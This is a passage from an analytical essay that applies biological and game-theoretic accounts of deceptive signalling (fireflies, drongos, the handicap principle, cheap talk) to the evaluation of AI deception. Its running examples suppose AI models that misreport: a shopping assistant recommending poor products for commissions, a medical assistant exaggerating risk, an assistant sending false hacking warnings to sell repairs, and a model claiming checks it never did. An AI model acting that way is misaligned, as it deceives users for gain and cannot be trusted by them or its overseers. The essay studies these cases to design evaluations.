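Chen and colleagues want a definition that lets researchers detect deception "without presupposing the existence of mental states". Their third condition fits badly with that aim because it refers to a belief, which is a mental state. They could reply that they mainly wanted to avoid intentions, and that believing something is different from intending to mislead. But an evaluator would still have to find out what a model believes, whereas Searcy and Nowicki only require a comparison with the world. Chen and colleagues seem undecided, because elsewhere they describe deception as causing false beliefs.

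The two comparisons disagree when the sender is wrong. Suppose the assistant misreads a specification, rates a poor product as good, and recommends it. The user buys it, and the assistant earns a commission. This meets all of Searcy and Nowicki's conditions for deception, read literally, but it fails Chen and colleagues' third condition because the user now believes what the assistant believes. Now suppose the assistant rates a product as poor, recommends it anyway for the commission, and the product turns out to be good. This is deception under Chen and colleagues' definition but not under Searcy and Nowicki's. Chen and colleagues' definition seems better in both cases. A safety tester would want to know about the second assistant, because the next product it recommends this way may actually be poor.

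The third condition is therefore worth keeping if evaluators can apply it without referring to mental states. They could replace the model's "belief" with the answer it gives when nothing depends on the answer. For example, an evaluator could ask the same model whether the product is good when no commission is on offer, and compare that answer with what the user came to believe. Chen and colleagues do not propose this extension of the definition. One difficulty with it is that a model may change its answer merely because the question is worded differently.

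The three conditions also have a gap. Suppose the assistant truthfully warns that a product is poor, and a suspicious user decides it must be good and buys it. The assistant earns a commission, her purchase is reasonable given what she believes, and her belief differs from the assistant's. Under the definition as written, the truthful warning is deceptive. Chen and colleagues evidently don't intend this, because they say a deceptive signal has to cause the false belief.

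They distinguish deception from hallucination, in which a language model makes things up, by looking for patterns over many conversations. A model that invents a citation may please the user, but the benefit could be a coincidence. They treat false statements as deceptive if the model makes them more often when they benefit the model more, makes them consistently in similar situations, and if the statements measurably change what people believe and do. With the shopping assistant, an evaluator could raise the commission on some poor products and check whether the false recommendations shift towards those products.

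### Mimicry and well-informed receivers

Under the accuracy test, one of the best-known cases of animal deception does not qualify as deception. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that come. Once the males' responses reflect the odds, a flash indicates that either a mate or a predator is nearby, in the usual proportions. It rules out only the possibility that neither is there, so, as with the empty cup, the male's probabilities become more accurate even when the flash leads him to a predator. Fallis and Lewis accepted that the predator is being "sneaky" but not deceptive. Birch regards this as a serious mismatch with biology, where mimicry is a core example of deception.

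The paid adviser has the same problem. Suppose that at *x* = 1/3 the 20 poor products it recommends all come from one maker, and the other 40 poor products come from elsewhere. We can then divide the products into three kinds: good, poor from this maker, and poor from anyone else. A recommendation raises the probability of the first from 0.40 to 0.67 and of the second from 0.20 to 0.33, and rules out the third. If the user is looking at one of this maker's poor products, the recommendation raises the probability she assigns to the truth and improves her Brier score from 0.96 to 0.89. It therefore no longer counts as misleading, although the assistant has done the same thing as before and only our division of the products has changed.

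This happens because a purely statistical account cannot determine what a recommendation means. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a child learning a word. If a speaker says "dog" while pointing at a dog four times out of five and at a tree the fifth time, the child could conclude that the speaker lies 20% of the time. The child could equally conclude that "dog" means something that is probably a dog and possibly a tree, in which case the speaker never lies.

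Skyrms and Barrett answer that a signal gets its meaning from situations where sender and receiver have common interests. The boy who cries wolf doesn't change what "wolf" means, and people who sell fake designer handbags don't change what the brand name means, even if they account for most of its uses. The firefly's flash means "I am a receptive *Photinus* female" because that is what it conveys between partners who both want to mate, so the predator's version is false. Fallis and Lewis have since moved towards this view. *Animal deception and the content of signals* (Fallis and Lewis, 2021) offers a new account of what signals mean, on which mimicry does mislead the receiver.

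The same answer works for the shopping assistant. When an adviser earns no commission and the customer wants good advice, a recommendation means that the product is good. An evaluator should therefore measure the user's belief about whether the product is good, and not give the assistant credit for improving her belief about who manufactured it.

### Helpful lies and fair compromises

Some definitions of deception, including Skyrms's main one, require that the receiver be left worse off, which rules out helpful deception. Birch thinks this discourages biologists from looking for cases of it, and offers a possible example. Adult pied babblers, birds of southern Africa, make a purring call when they bring food, and their chicks learn to come when they hear it. In the first days after the young leave the nest, adults also purr just after an alarm call, when they have no food. The young birds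 come towards them and so move away from the predator.

On Birch's definition, a signal is deceptive if the receiver responds to it only because that response is beneficial in some other situation, which the signal makes seem more likely. The young babbler approaches because purring has meant food, not because approaching helps it escape a predator. The sender must be following a strategy that selection has maintained partly because of this response, but either party can benefit. This definition covers the firefly, since the male approaches only because flashes have led to mates. It also seems to cover the paid adviser, if we let training stand in for selection, since the user buys because recommended products have often been good.

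Birch knows of only one convincing case of deception that benefits the receiver and expects others to be rare, because the sender has to know better than the receiver what is good for the receiver. This is sometimes true of parents and their young, and perhaps of a medical AI assistant and a patient. Suppose the assistant exaggerates the danger of a mole so that its user will see a doctor, and the visit does her good. The exaggeration isn't manipulation on the first view, because she is better off. It is deceptive under Birch's definition if training favoured it because patients then see doctors, and under Kenton and colleagues' definition if it also earns the assistant reward. Evaluators who record it as deception can still decide that it did no harm, but if they look only at outcomes, they will miss the exaggeration.

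Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, objects instead that the definition also covers arrangements that are fair to both sides. His example is a game from Skyrms's book, with a story supplied by Fallis and Lewis. Females of an imaginary species live on land, in water or both, and the three types are equally common. A male can't tell them apart and has to choose where to mate. The table gives the female's payoff first and the male's second.

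| | Mate on land | Mate in water | Mate on the beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Land female** | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| **Amphibious female** | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| **Aquatic female** | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Land and amphibious females want to meet on the beach, while the male would rather know the female's type. Martínez describes a compromise halfway between the best arrangement for each side, with average payoffs of 7.33 for females and 9.33 for males. Land females send a "beach" signal 70% of the time, and amphibious females send it 30% of the time. When an amphibious female sends it, the male's probability that she is amphibious falls from 33% to 30%, and his probability that she lives on land rises to 70%. By the usual accuracy measures, he has been misled. She gets 10 instead of 2, and he gets 8 instead of 10, so the signal is deceptive by Skyrms's definition. Martínez doesn't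 dispute that definition, but thinks it "somewhat awkward" to say that she manipulates him in such a balanced arrangement. The male has power too, since he can refuse to go to the beach.

The example shows that a signal can be deceptive even when the overall arrangement isn't exploitative. But the two sides could reach the same compromise without misleading anyone, at least by Fallis and Lewis's measure, if land and amphibious females each sent "beach" half the time and otherwise revealed their type, while aquatic females always revealed theirs. The averages would still be 7.33 and 9.33, but "beach" would now leave the land and amphibious types equally likely, which is vague but not misleading.

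A company could similarly defend its shopping assistant as a fair exchange, since at *x* = 1/3 the user gains 2 per session and commissions keep the service free. But honest advice would be worth 4 per session to her and would cost the company only 0.2 in lost commission. The company could charge her that 0.2, earn just as much, and leave her with 3.8. *Comment on "Deception as Cooperation"*, a reply to Martínez on LessWrong, accepts that different parties want to communicate different things, but still distinguishes signals designed to reflect what matters for someone's decision from signals designed to control it. The assistant's false recommendations are clearly designed to control the user's decision.

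### Misleading with true statements

An assistant can deceive without saying anything false. Suppose that instead of calling a product good, it says, truthfully, that the product has hundreds of five-star reviews. It says this about every good product and about a third of the poor ones, which also have hundreds of one-star reviews. A user who hears it raises her probability that the product is good from 0.40 to 0.67, just as she did after the false recommendation. A fact-checker who looked only at the assistant's sentences would find nothing wrong, but definitions based on what the receiver comes to believe treat the two cases alike.

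Choosing what evidence to produce is harder to classify. Chen and colleagues give Bayesian persuasion as an example of deception, but Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor doesn't meet their third condition. He knows no more than the judge, so they both think an incriminated defendant has an even chance of being guilty. By the accuracy measure, he misleads her about the 30 innocent people his investigation incriminates, although her beliefs become more accurate on average across all 100 defendants.

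The definitions also disagree about silence. Suppose a user has chosen a kettle, and the assistant knows that the manufacturer has recalled it but says nothing. If the silence doesn't change her belief about the kettle, Fallis and Lewis would say that the assistant has left her unaware of the recall without deceiving her, while Kenton and colleagues would count it as deception if the assistant gains. But if she expects the assistant to warn her about recalls, its silence makes her more confident that the kettle is safe, which misleads her by Fallis and Lewis's standard too. An assistant that usually gives such warnings can therefore deceive people by omitting one, and an evaluator needs to know what users take its silence to mean to tell whether it has.

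## Third view: an honest signal is one that survives the receiver's adaptation

An assistant that recommends every product earns its 100 commissions in 100 sessions only while users don't know what it is doing. This suggests another test, under which a signal is honest if receivers would keep responding to it after fully adapting to it, and manipulative if they respond only because they haven't yet adapted. Biologists mostly use this reasoning to explain why honest signals exist, so using it to define honesty extends it beyond its usual purpose.

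### Why receivers stop listening

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone in a population follows it, no rare alternative does better. Driving on the right is stable in France, because a lone driver on the left will soon crash. Driving on the left is stable in Britain for the same reason, so stability doesn't show that an arrangement is the best.

Searcy and Nowicki describe how John Maynard Smith and his colleagues applied this idea to threats in the 1970s. Suppose that evenly matched animals signal how far they will escalate, and whichever signals less gives way. A population of truthful signallers would not be stable, because an animal that always signalled the highest level would win many contests without fighting, and cheats like it would become more common. Eventually the signal would predict an animal's behaviour so poorly that its rivals would do better to ignore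 it. Maynard Smith and Harper later argued that most signals must be reliable, "otherwise receivers of signals would ignore them".

Many of the models use a slightly weaker condition from economics, the Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy if the other side doesn't change. It is weaker because an alternative strategy that does equally well can still spread by chance.

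### Why talk alone fails

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and isn't bound by it. The shopping assistant's recommendations are cheap talk. The assistant gains by recommending every product as long as users follow its recommendations, so users who understand this incentive stop following them.

A compromise such as *x* = 1/3 isn't stable either. The assistant would keep quiet about a poor product only if silence were as likely to lead to a sale as a recommendation. But users know that a product it doesn't recommend is poor, so silence never leads to a sale. In the only stable outcome, which game theorists call babbling, recommendations don't sell anything.

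The assistant wants a sale whatever the facts are. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies senders whose preferences are closer to the receiver's than the assistant's are, and proves that in equilibrium such a sender reports only a range that contains the truth. Under some further assumptions, the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar.

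Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave language models a number-guessing game that shows why vagueness helps. The sender sees a number between 0 and 1 and scores best if the receiver guesses 0.12 too high. Exact reports aren't stable, because the sender adds 0.12, the receiver learns to subtract it, and the sender then has a reason to add more. But the sender can credibly say whether the number is above or below 0.26. The receiver then guesses the middle of the range, either 0.13 or 0.63. A sender that sees 0.2 would like a guess of 0.32, which is closer to 0.13 than to 0.63, so it truthfully reports that the number is below 0.26.

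With this bias, the sender can credibly distinguish at most two ranges. The receiver's average squared error is about 0.035, compared with 0.083 if it ignores the sender. Once the bias reaches 0.25, the sender can't say anything useful. The language models mostly reported the truth plus their bias, which revealed more than the theory predicts would last.

A small change also makes the shopping assistant credible. Suppose the user is choosing between two products, each with a 40% chance of being good, and the assistant earns the same commission on both. It gains nothing by pointing to the worse one. If it points to the better one, she gets a good product unless both are poor, which happens 36% of the time. Buying is then worth

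0.64 × 10 − 0.36 × 10 = 2.8

to her, and she will keep buying even if she knows exactly how the assistant works. She still can't rely on it to tell her to buy neither. And if one maker starts paying a higher commission, the assistant will always point to that maker's product, and its advice becomes worthless again.

### How much common interest is enough?

Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013), in *Communication and Common Interest*, used a computer to search for honest cheap talk in thousands of randomly generated games. In each game the world is in one of three equally likely states. The sender sees the state and sends one of three signals, and the receiver responds with one of three acts. The payoffs are random whole numbers from 0 to 99.

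They measured common interest by comparing how the two players rank the acts in each state. For each pair of acts, they checked whether the players agree about which is better, then averaged over the states and rescaled the result to get a number, *C*, which is 1 if the players always agree and 0 if their rankings are always reversed. The researchers generated 1,500 games at each level of *C* and looked for equilibria in which the receiver's acts carry some information about the state, since that can happen only if the sender's signals are informative and the receiver uses them.

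Games with more common interest were more likely to have such an equilibrium, but some had none even when *C* was 1. In about one in nine games with *C* = 1, the same act was best in every state, so the receiver had no use for advice.

More surprisingly, a few games with *C* = 0 had an informative equilibrium. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez constructed a simple example, shown here with the sender's payoff first.

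| | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State 1** | 5, 5 | 6, 0 | 0, 6 |
| **State 2** | 2, 4 | 0, 6 | 6, 0 |
| **State 3** | 2, 1 | 3, 0 | 0, 3 |

The sender uses only two signals, red and blue. It sends red in state 1, blue in state 3, and chooses between them with equal probability in state 2. The receiver responds to red with act 1. Act 3 would pay the receiver more in state 1 (6 instead of 5), but one red signal in three comes from state 2, where act 3 pays it nothing. The receiver responds to blue with act 2 two-thirds of the time and act 3 otherwise. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, and the acts carry 0.67 bits of information about the state, out of a possible 1.58.

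This equilibrium is fragile, because the receiver could respond to both signals with act 1 and lose nothing. It also depends on some common interest that *C* doesn't capture, since both players get nearly their highest payoffs from act 1 in state 1. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez found another example using a stricter measure, but they don't claim that informative equilibria exist in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always exactly the other's loss. In those games, every equilibrium gives both players the same payoffs as babbling, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*.

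Martínez and Godfrey-Smith (2015), in *Common Interest and Signaling Games*, then checked whether evolving populations would reach these outcomes. They ran 15 million simulations in which more successful strategies became more common. The share of runs in which communication evolved at each level of *C* had a correlation of 0.999 with the earlier results.

At *C* = 0, communication survived in about one run in 50, but none of those runs settled into an equilibrium. Many were endless arms races in which receivers learned to use the signals against the senders, senders changed what the signals meant, and receivers learned the new meanings. With mutation added, communication at *C* = 0 disappeared.

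Common interest predicts what happens across many games, but it can mislead about a particular one. The shopping assistant and its user agree about the 40% of products that are good and disagree about the poor ones, so *C* is 0.4. Yet the assistant's recommendations can't stay informative, because it always prefers the same act. People may also communicate more than a simple model of conflict suggests. *Communication without common interest*, a laboratory experiment published in 2020, found partial communication even when the players' interests diverged and the cost of signalling was too low to align them.

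### Dealing with the same sender again

Most of these models ignore the possibility that the same sender and receiver will meet again. *Cheap talk when interests conflict* (Silk, Kaldor and Boyd, 2000) showed that repeated meetings can keep easy-to-produce signals honest even when interests conflict. Its example is female rhesus macaques, which use such calls honestly to make interactions with one another easier.

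A receiver can keep a sender honest without catching it in a lie. *Honesty through repeated interactions* (Rich and Zollman, 2015) models a chick that begs from a parent. The parent wants to feed the chick only when it is hungry but can't tell when that is, and the chick wants food either way. If they met only once and begging took very little effort, a chick that wasn't hungry would beg too. But suppose the parent knows that chicks are hungry 30% of the time and ignores any chick that begs more often than that. The chick then does best to beg only when it is hungry, because food is worth most to it then.

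This solution doesn't work for the shopping assistant. A user could ignore an assistant that recommends more than 40% of products, but the assistant earns the same commission on poor and good products, so it has no reason to save its recommendations for the good ones.

She needs to be able to learn from her purchases. Suppose she finds out whether each product is good after buying it, and leaves permanently after the first poor one. An honest assistant earns 0.4 per session on average. Recommending a poor product earns it 1 immediately but loses all her future business, so honesty pays if the assistant expects at least 2.5 more sessions with her. If she recognises only one poor product in five, it must expect at least 12.5. A grocery assistant could easily meet that condition. A pension assistant probably couldn't, because its customers rarely choose a pension and may not learn for decades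 whether they chose well.

Receivers can also adapt to particular senders. Siberian jays live in family groups and call when they see a perched hawk, but neighbours steal food by giving the same call when there is no hawk. Cunha and Griesser (2021), in *Who do you trust?*, report that false calls occurred about every fifth day, while jays encountered a perched hawk only about once every 8.5 months. The researchers played recorded calls to breeding birds that were feeding alone. The birds left an average of 0.3 seconds after hearing a former group member, even though the two had not lived together for at least two years, but took 20 seconds to leave after hearing a neighbour. However, in an earlier experiment, breeders accompanied by young birds fled regardless of who called, perhaps because the young have to learn what the call means. Their response may be why neighbours still benefit from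 false calls.

### How deception lasts

Adaptation doesn't always eliminate deception, partly because ignoring a true signal can be very harmful. The fork-tailed drongo, an African bird, steals food from meerkats and other animals by scaring them away with false alarm calls. As National Geographic's *The bird that cries hawk* explains, a meerkat that reacts to a false alarm loses a meal, but one that ignores a true alarm may lose its life. If being caught by a predator is 100 times as bad as missing a meal, the meerkat should flee as long as more than one alarm in 100 is true.

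An AI system could exploit the same imbalance. Suppose that one online account in 200 has been hacked, that a hacked account costs its owner $1,000 if she does nothing, and that an assistant sells a $10 repair. Without a warning, an owner shouldn't buy the repair, because her expected loss is only $5. The assistant warns the owner of every hacked account, plus 19 other people for each of them. An owner who gets a warning now has an expected loss of $50, so she should pay the $10 even if she knows that 95% of the warnings are false, and the deception could continue indefinitely.

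Deception can also persist if it is rare enough. If one shopping assistant in ten recommends everything and the rest are honest, a recommended product still has an 87% chance of being good. A user who can't tell the assistants apart should keep listening until dishonest ones make up two-thirds of the market. But dishonest assistants earn more, so deception will stay rare only if something stops them from spreading. *Why Animals Lie* (Rowell, Ellner and Reeve, 2006) offers one explanation for how a substantial amount of deception can last without listeners losing all belief. As The New York Times (2006) described the model, a signaller has two listeners instead of one, as when a rival overhears a message meant for a partner. Honesty may be the signaller's best strategy with one listener but not the other, and in the model honesty and deception can stably coexist.

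A third possibility is a sensory trap, a signal that triggers a response the receiver needs for something else. Female cuckoos lay their eggs in other birds' nests and have a call that resembles a hawk's. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2022) played this call to two populations of oriental reed warblers with different histories of cuckoo parasitism, in *Female Cuckoo Calls Deceive Their Hosts by Evoking Nest-Leaving Behavior*. Both populations left their nests more often after hearing it than after hearing male cuckoos or doves. A warbler that stopped reacting to the call might save its nest from a cuckoo, but it would be in danger when a real hawk came.

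Senders can also keep deceiving receivers by varying their signals. According to *Data from: Deception by flexible alarm mimicry in an African bird* (2015), the drongos' victims respond less when a false alarm is repeated, but not when the drongo varies its call, and drongos can mimic the alarms of the species they are robbing. Receivers do sometimes adapt. In *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, Wheeler and Hammerschmidt (2012) note that capuchin monkeys often ignore alarms given during competition for food. But *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?* reports that golden snub-nosed monkeys responded to alarms most often when competition was high, which is also when false alarms were most common.

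In *A general signalling theory*, Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025) conclude that signals need not be honest to persist, "not even on average". They object to treating deception as a marginal behaviour. They cite harmless butterflies that look like poisonous ones, and male cuttlefish that court a female with one side of the body while displaying a female's pattern to a rival male on the other.

Whether this contradicts the usual view depends on which signals we average over. A warbler may benefit on average from fleeing everything that sounds like a hawk, even though it loses whenever the caller is a cuckoo. Similarly, people may trust fluent, confident explanations because the humans who gave them usually knew the subject. An AI system could benefit from that trust without having earned it. So even if people keep responding to fluent advice, that doesn't show that a particular system's advice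 is honest.

### What replaces evolution for AI?

If a model's training and its users' learning stand in for natural selection, the model can adapt much faster than its users. Within weeks, a company can compare two versions of its shopping assistant over thousands of conversations and switch to the one that sells more. Someone who buys a mattress every ten years gets few chances to notice that the advice has become worse, and the model that advised them will probably have been replaced before they buy another.

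Stable influence today is weak evidence that an AI is honest. The influence may persist because it benefits users, or because they haven't had time to adapt. Waiting to find out would expose them to any harm in the meantime. How well people learn to discount misleading AI is a separate, empirical question.

We can instead suppose that receivers have already adapted, and ask **whether the influence would persist if the receiver knew the sender's policy**, meaning what the sender says in each situation, including how often it says something false. This question extends the biology and economics, and none of these authors proposes it as a test for AI. But it fits Crawford and Sobel's model well, because their receiver has rational expectations, meaning she correctly anticipates how the sender behaves.

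A shopping assistant that recommends everything fails the test, since users who knew its policy would stop buying. At *x* = 1/3 it passes, because a recommended product has a 67% chance of being good. The result also depends on which influence we measure. A user who believed every recommendation would pay up to 10 more than the listed price for a recommended product, but one who knew the policy would pay only about 3.3 more. If the assistant uses her trust to raise the price by more than that, she buys only because she doesn't know the policy.

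This test can disagree with the first two views. The medical assistant that exaggerates the danger of a mole passes the first test but may fail this one, because its user might not go to the doctor if she knew about the exaggeration. The false hacking warnings count as manipulation under the second view, since each one deceives someone for profit, but they pass this test because informed customers would still pay. To object to those warnings, we have to compare the assistant with an honest one, which would have saved most of its customers $10.

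Knowing the policy may not be enough to resist it. A shopper might know that a countdown timer is fake and still hurry, much as a warbler might flee from a call that usually comes from a cuckoo. If evaluators tell real users about a policy and the influence persists, they should also check whether a user acting in her own best interests would respond the same way. Otherwise, the most effective sensory traps would pass as honest signals.

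The test also checks stability only on the receiver's side. At *x* = 1/3, the user has no reason to change her behaviour, but the assistant would earn more by recommending more poor products. A company that told its users the policy and then retrained the model could raise *x* before the users noticed, so a pass applies only to the version the evaluators tested.

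## Fourth view: honesty depends on what cheating would cost

Nothing in the example so far stops the shopping assistant from recommending more poor products. On the fourth view, a signal is honest if the sender would lose more than it would gain by sending a false one. Biologists arrived at this idea from a mistaken one, that honest senders must themselves give something up.

### The handicap principle

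In 1975, the biologist Amotz Zahavi argued that a peacock's train is a reliable signal because it is a handicap. The train takes energy to grow and makes the peacock easier for predators to catch, so only a male in excellent condition can survive with a huge one. A peahen can therefore treat the train as proof of his condition. Zahavi later wrote that reliable signals "have to be costly" and even wasteful, because wasting something shows that one has plenty of it. *The Handicap Principle*, a 2020 critique by Dustin Penn and Szabolcs Számadó, recounts that he applied the idea to all communication, including human language, art and signals between the cells of one body.

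Early critics objected that natural selection doesn't normally favour waste. Many biologists changed their minds in 1990, when Alan Grafen published a mathematical model that seemed to prove Zahavi right. *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001) gives a short version of the model. A male of quality *q*, between 0.2 and 0.8, displays at level *s* and survives with probability *q*ˢ. His mating success is *r*^0.3, where *r* is the female's response, and his fitness is his probability of survival multiplied by his mating success. The female does best when her response matches his true quality.

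If the poorest males don't display at all, the honest equilibrium is *s* = 0.3 × ln(ln 0.2 / ln *q*). The table compares a mediocre male (*q* = 0.4) with a good one (*q* = 0.8).

| | Display | Survival | Mating success | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mediocre male, honest** | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| **Mediocre male, copying the good one** | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| **Good male, honest** | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.82 |

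A mediocre male who copied the good male's display would mate more, but his risk of dying would rise so much that his fitness would fall. Honest display lowers survival for both males, but slightly less for the good male, although he displays more than three times as much. The mediocre male stays honest because of the loss he would suffer by cheating, shown in the second row, which no male suffers at equilibrium.

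Grafen nevertheless concluded that any trait that signals quality "must be a handicap". In *A general signalling theory*, Számadó and colleagues call this a logical error. The displays in Grafen's model are both honest and costly, but it doesn't follow that the cost makes them honest, or that every honest signal is costly. They add that Charles Godfray's model of begging chicks, which biologists also took as support for Zahavi, works differently. Begging costs every chick the same, and it stays honest because food is worth more to a hungry chick.

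### Why the price of honesty drops out

Write *D*(*q*, *q*′) for what a sender of quality *q* pays to claim quality *q*′, and *B*(*q*, *q*′) for what it gains if the receiver believes the claim. Honesty is stable if, for every false claim *q*′,

D(q, q′) − D(q, q) ≥ B(q, q′) − B(q, q).

The left side is the extra cost of the false claim, and the right side is its extra benefit. The cost of the honest claim, *D*(*q*, *q*), is only subtracted from the cost of the false one. If we add 10 to the cost of every claim, true or false, the 10s cancel and the condition stays the same.

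Honest signals can therefore have no cost. Lachmann and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model in which an animal can signal any quality up to its own at no cost but dies if it signals a higher one, so every animal signals its true quality. They admit that real costs rarely look like this, so they also construct smooth cost curves for the games that Grafen and Godfray had studied. They could make the cost of honest signalling as small as they liked, provided that the curve rose steeply enough just above the honest signal.

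Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, extended the result to a much wider class of games. Suppose a sender asks for an amount *z* of some resource, such as food, and the receiver is willing to give ẑ. If *B*(*z*) is now the sender's benefit from getting *z*, honesty requires that the sender's other gains and losses, *T*, have the form

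T(z) = K − B′(ẑ)(z − ẑ) − (½B″(ẑ) + ε)(z − ẑ)² + …

The second term cancels what the sender would gain by asking for slightly more. The third, with ε above zero, makes ẑ a maximum of the sender's payoff rather than a minimum. The constant *K* is what an honest sender gains (if positive) or loses (if negative) by producing the signal, whatever the receiver does. *K* can take any value without affecting what the other two terms do, so this gain or loss has no bearing on whether honesty is stable.

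Cost isn't enough to make a signal honest, either. Suppose the shopping assistant must pay a fee of 0.3 for every recommendation, true or false. It still earns 0.7 after the fee whether the product is good or poor, so it goes on recommending everything. If the fee rises above 1, it stops recommending anything, so no flat fee will make it recommend only the good products.

*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) reports an experiment that tested the theory on 196 students in Budapest. Some players were senders, of high or low quality, and others were receivers, who decided whether to give a sender a prize worth 1,200 forints to that sender. Receivers won only by rewarding high-quality senders and refusing low-quality ones. Depending on the treatment, a high-quality sender paid 100 forints to send the stronger of two signals, sent it free,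 or received 100 forints for sending it. The researchers separately varied how much more the stronger signal cost than the weaker one. The difference was zero for everyone in some treatments, 1,500 forints for everyone in others, and in the rest 1,500 for low-quality senders but only 200 for high-quality ones.

The theory predicts honesty only in the last case, where a bluff costs more than the prize and a truthful signal costs less. The students' behaviour depended far more on these differences than on the price of honesty. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the price of honesty varied by only 200 forints in all. But Zahavi's principle predicts that signals should have been unreliable when honest senders made money by sending them. The students were very honest in that condition when the differences were 1,500 and 200 forints.

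### When honest senders still pay

If honest signals can be free, we need another explanation for why peacocks use costly ones. Lachmann and colleagues compare them with male sparrows, whose black bibs indicate how well they fight. A bib costs almost nothing to grow, but other sparrows can test its owner by picking a fight, and they attack birds that fight worse than their bibs indicate. A peahen can't check a male's genes until she has raised his chicks, when it is too late to punish him. The researchers therefore expect low-cost signals where signaller and receiver share interests or the receiver can verify the claim, and costly signals elsewhere. Among people, they expect costly signals in one-off dealings, for claims nobody can check, and when the gain from lying would outweigh the likely punishment.

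Whether people punish a lie also depends on its direction. In their example, a dealer is selling a car that does 20 miles to the gallon. The buyer may sue him or ruin his reputation if he says it does 30, but is unlikely to mind if he says 10, which is just as false.

Some researchers still defend the name "costly signalling". Biernaskie and colleagues argued in 2014 that the theory is fundamentally about the potential cost of faking a signal, so it covers signals that cost honest senders almost nothing. In *How online misinformation works*, Marsili (2025) uses the theory to explain why people mostly tell the truth, and distinguishes the cost of producing a signal from deterrents such as retaliation and a bad reputation. Researchers who define costly signalling by the cost of faking agree with its critics that honesty depends on what cheating would cost. Számadó and colleagues would still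 drop the name and speak of trade-offs instead, because a cost deters cheating only if it outweighs the benefit.

This dispute is largely about words, but it has influenced what biologists measure. Many studies looked for costs to honest animals. Számadó and colleagues list peacocks' trains, deer antlers and chicks' begging among the cases where researchers failed to find what the theory predicted. A more informative experiment is to alter a signal, for example by giving a weak sparrow a bigger bib, and see what happens to the bluffer. István Zachar, one of the critics, says in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *Why are some animal and human signals honest while others are deceptive* that the real question is what a signal would cost a particular sender.

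### Fining the paid adviser

Suppose an inspector catches each false recommendation with probability 0.25. The shopping assistant then pays a fine of *F* commissions, though it keeps the commission it earned. On average, recommending a poor product is worth

1 − 0.25*F*,

which is negative if the fine is above 4. With a fine of 5, each false recommendation loses the assistant 0.25, so it does best to recommend only good products. It then earns 0.4 per session, the user gains 4, and the assistant never pays the fine. Anyone who looked for the cost of honesty in the assistant's accounts would find nothing.

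In general, the fine must exceed 1/*p* commissions, where *p* is the chance of getting caught. If the inspector catches only one false recommendation in 100, the fine must exceed 100 commissions.

Large fines can deter true recommendations if the inspector makes mistakes. If he wrongly condemns 2% of true recommendations, a fine of 5 costs an honest assistant 0.04 per session, a tenth of its income. A fine above 50 would make even true recommendations unprofitable, so the assistant would stop making any. If the inspector has a 25% chance of catching a false recommendation, any fine between 4 and 50 works. If he has only a 1% chance, no fine works, because he would punish true recommendations more often than false ones. Lachmann and colleagues describe the same problem in sparrows, which would have many needless fights if they often misread one another's bibs, even if every bib were honest.

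The chance of getting caught also varies from claim to claim. An inspector can weigh a laptop that the assistant calls light, but can't easily refute a claim that it is a pleasure to use. After being fined, the assistant might stop making false claims about weight and make more about how pleasant the laptop is to use.

This view can give a different verdict from the other three. Suppose an assistant recommends only good products, even though no fine is in force. It passes the other three tests because it leaves its user better off, gives her no false beliefs, and would keep her trust if she knew its policy. Its honesty is insecure by the fourth test, since it would gain from lying. In the biological models, any lie that benefits the sender eventually evolves. A developer, however, might train a model to tell the truth even when lying would benefit it, and if the training held, the model would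 be honest without any penalty. The cost of cheating therefore seems more useful for deciding whether to trust an unfamiliar sender than for deciding whether a particular message is manipulative.

### When effort stops being evidence

People often judge a message by how much work seems to have gone into it. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2025) explain in *Undermining Mental Proof* why this used to be reasonable. They define a mental proof as an observable action that certifies something unobservable about a person's mind. For example, a thoughtful apology shows that the writer understands what went wrong and cares enough to spend time writing the apology.

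To put numbers on Wojtowicz and DeDeo's argument, suppose a detailed letter to an employer takes 2 units of effort from a keen applicant and 8 from an indifferent one, and that seeming keen is worth 5. Only keen applicants write, so the letter is good evidence of keenness. If AI reduces the effort to 1 for both, everyone writes, and the letter no longer shows who is keen. If AI instead halves the effort for each, to 1 and 4, the letter still works when seeming keen is worth 3, but not when it is worth 5. Wojtowicz and DeDeo draw the same general conclusion, that a signal stops working if the effort becomes equal for both kinds of sender and weakens if it shrinks in proportion.

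They cite experiments by Ella Glikson and Omri Asscher in which people rated an apology as less sincere, and were less willing to forgive, when the writer had relied heavily on AI. Using AI only to correct spelling and grammar made no difference. Readers apparently cared about the writer's effort, and they could take the lack of it into account because they knew about the AI.

When the AI is the speaker, readers can infer even less from its effort. A language model generates text piece by piece, so a longer answer takes more computing, but a false answer takes about as much as a true one of the same length. The extra cost of a false claim, the left side of the inequality above, is therefore close to zero.

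Raising the penalty for using particular words wouldn't keep speakers honest. Lachmann and colleagues imagine a man who begs food from a relative using only words for three foods and three numbers. The penalty for saying "two" must be large enough to stop him asking for two goats when he needs one, but a penalty that large would also stop him ever asking for two apples. The penalty has to depend on what the whole sentence claims, which is easier to arrange if receivers impose it than if it comes from the mechanics of producing speech.

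Careful work can still take a model more computation, since it involves searching for sources and checking claims. But someone who reads only the finished answer can't see whether the model did this work, and the model can write that it checked when it didn't.

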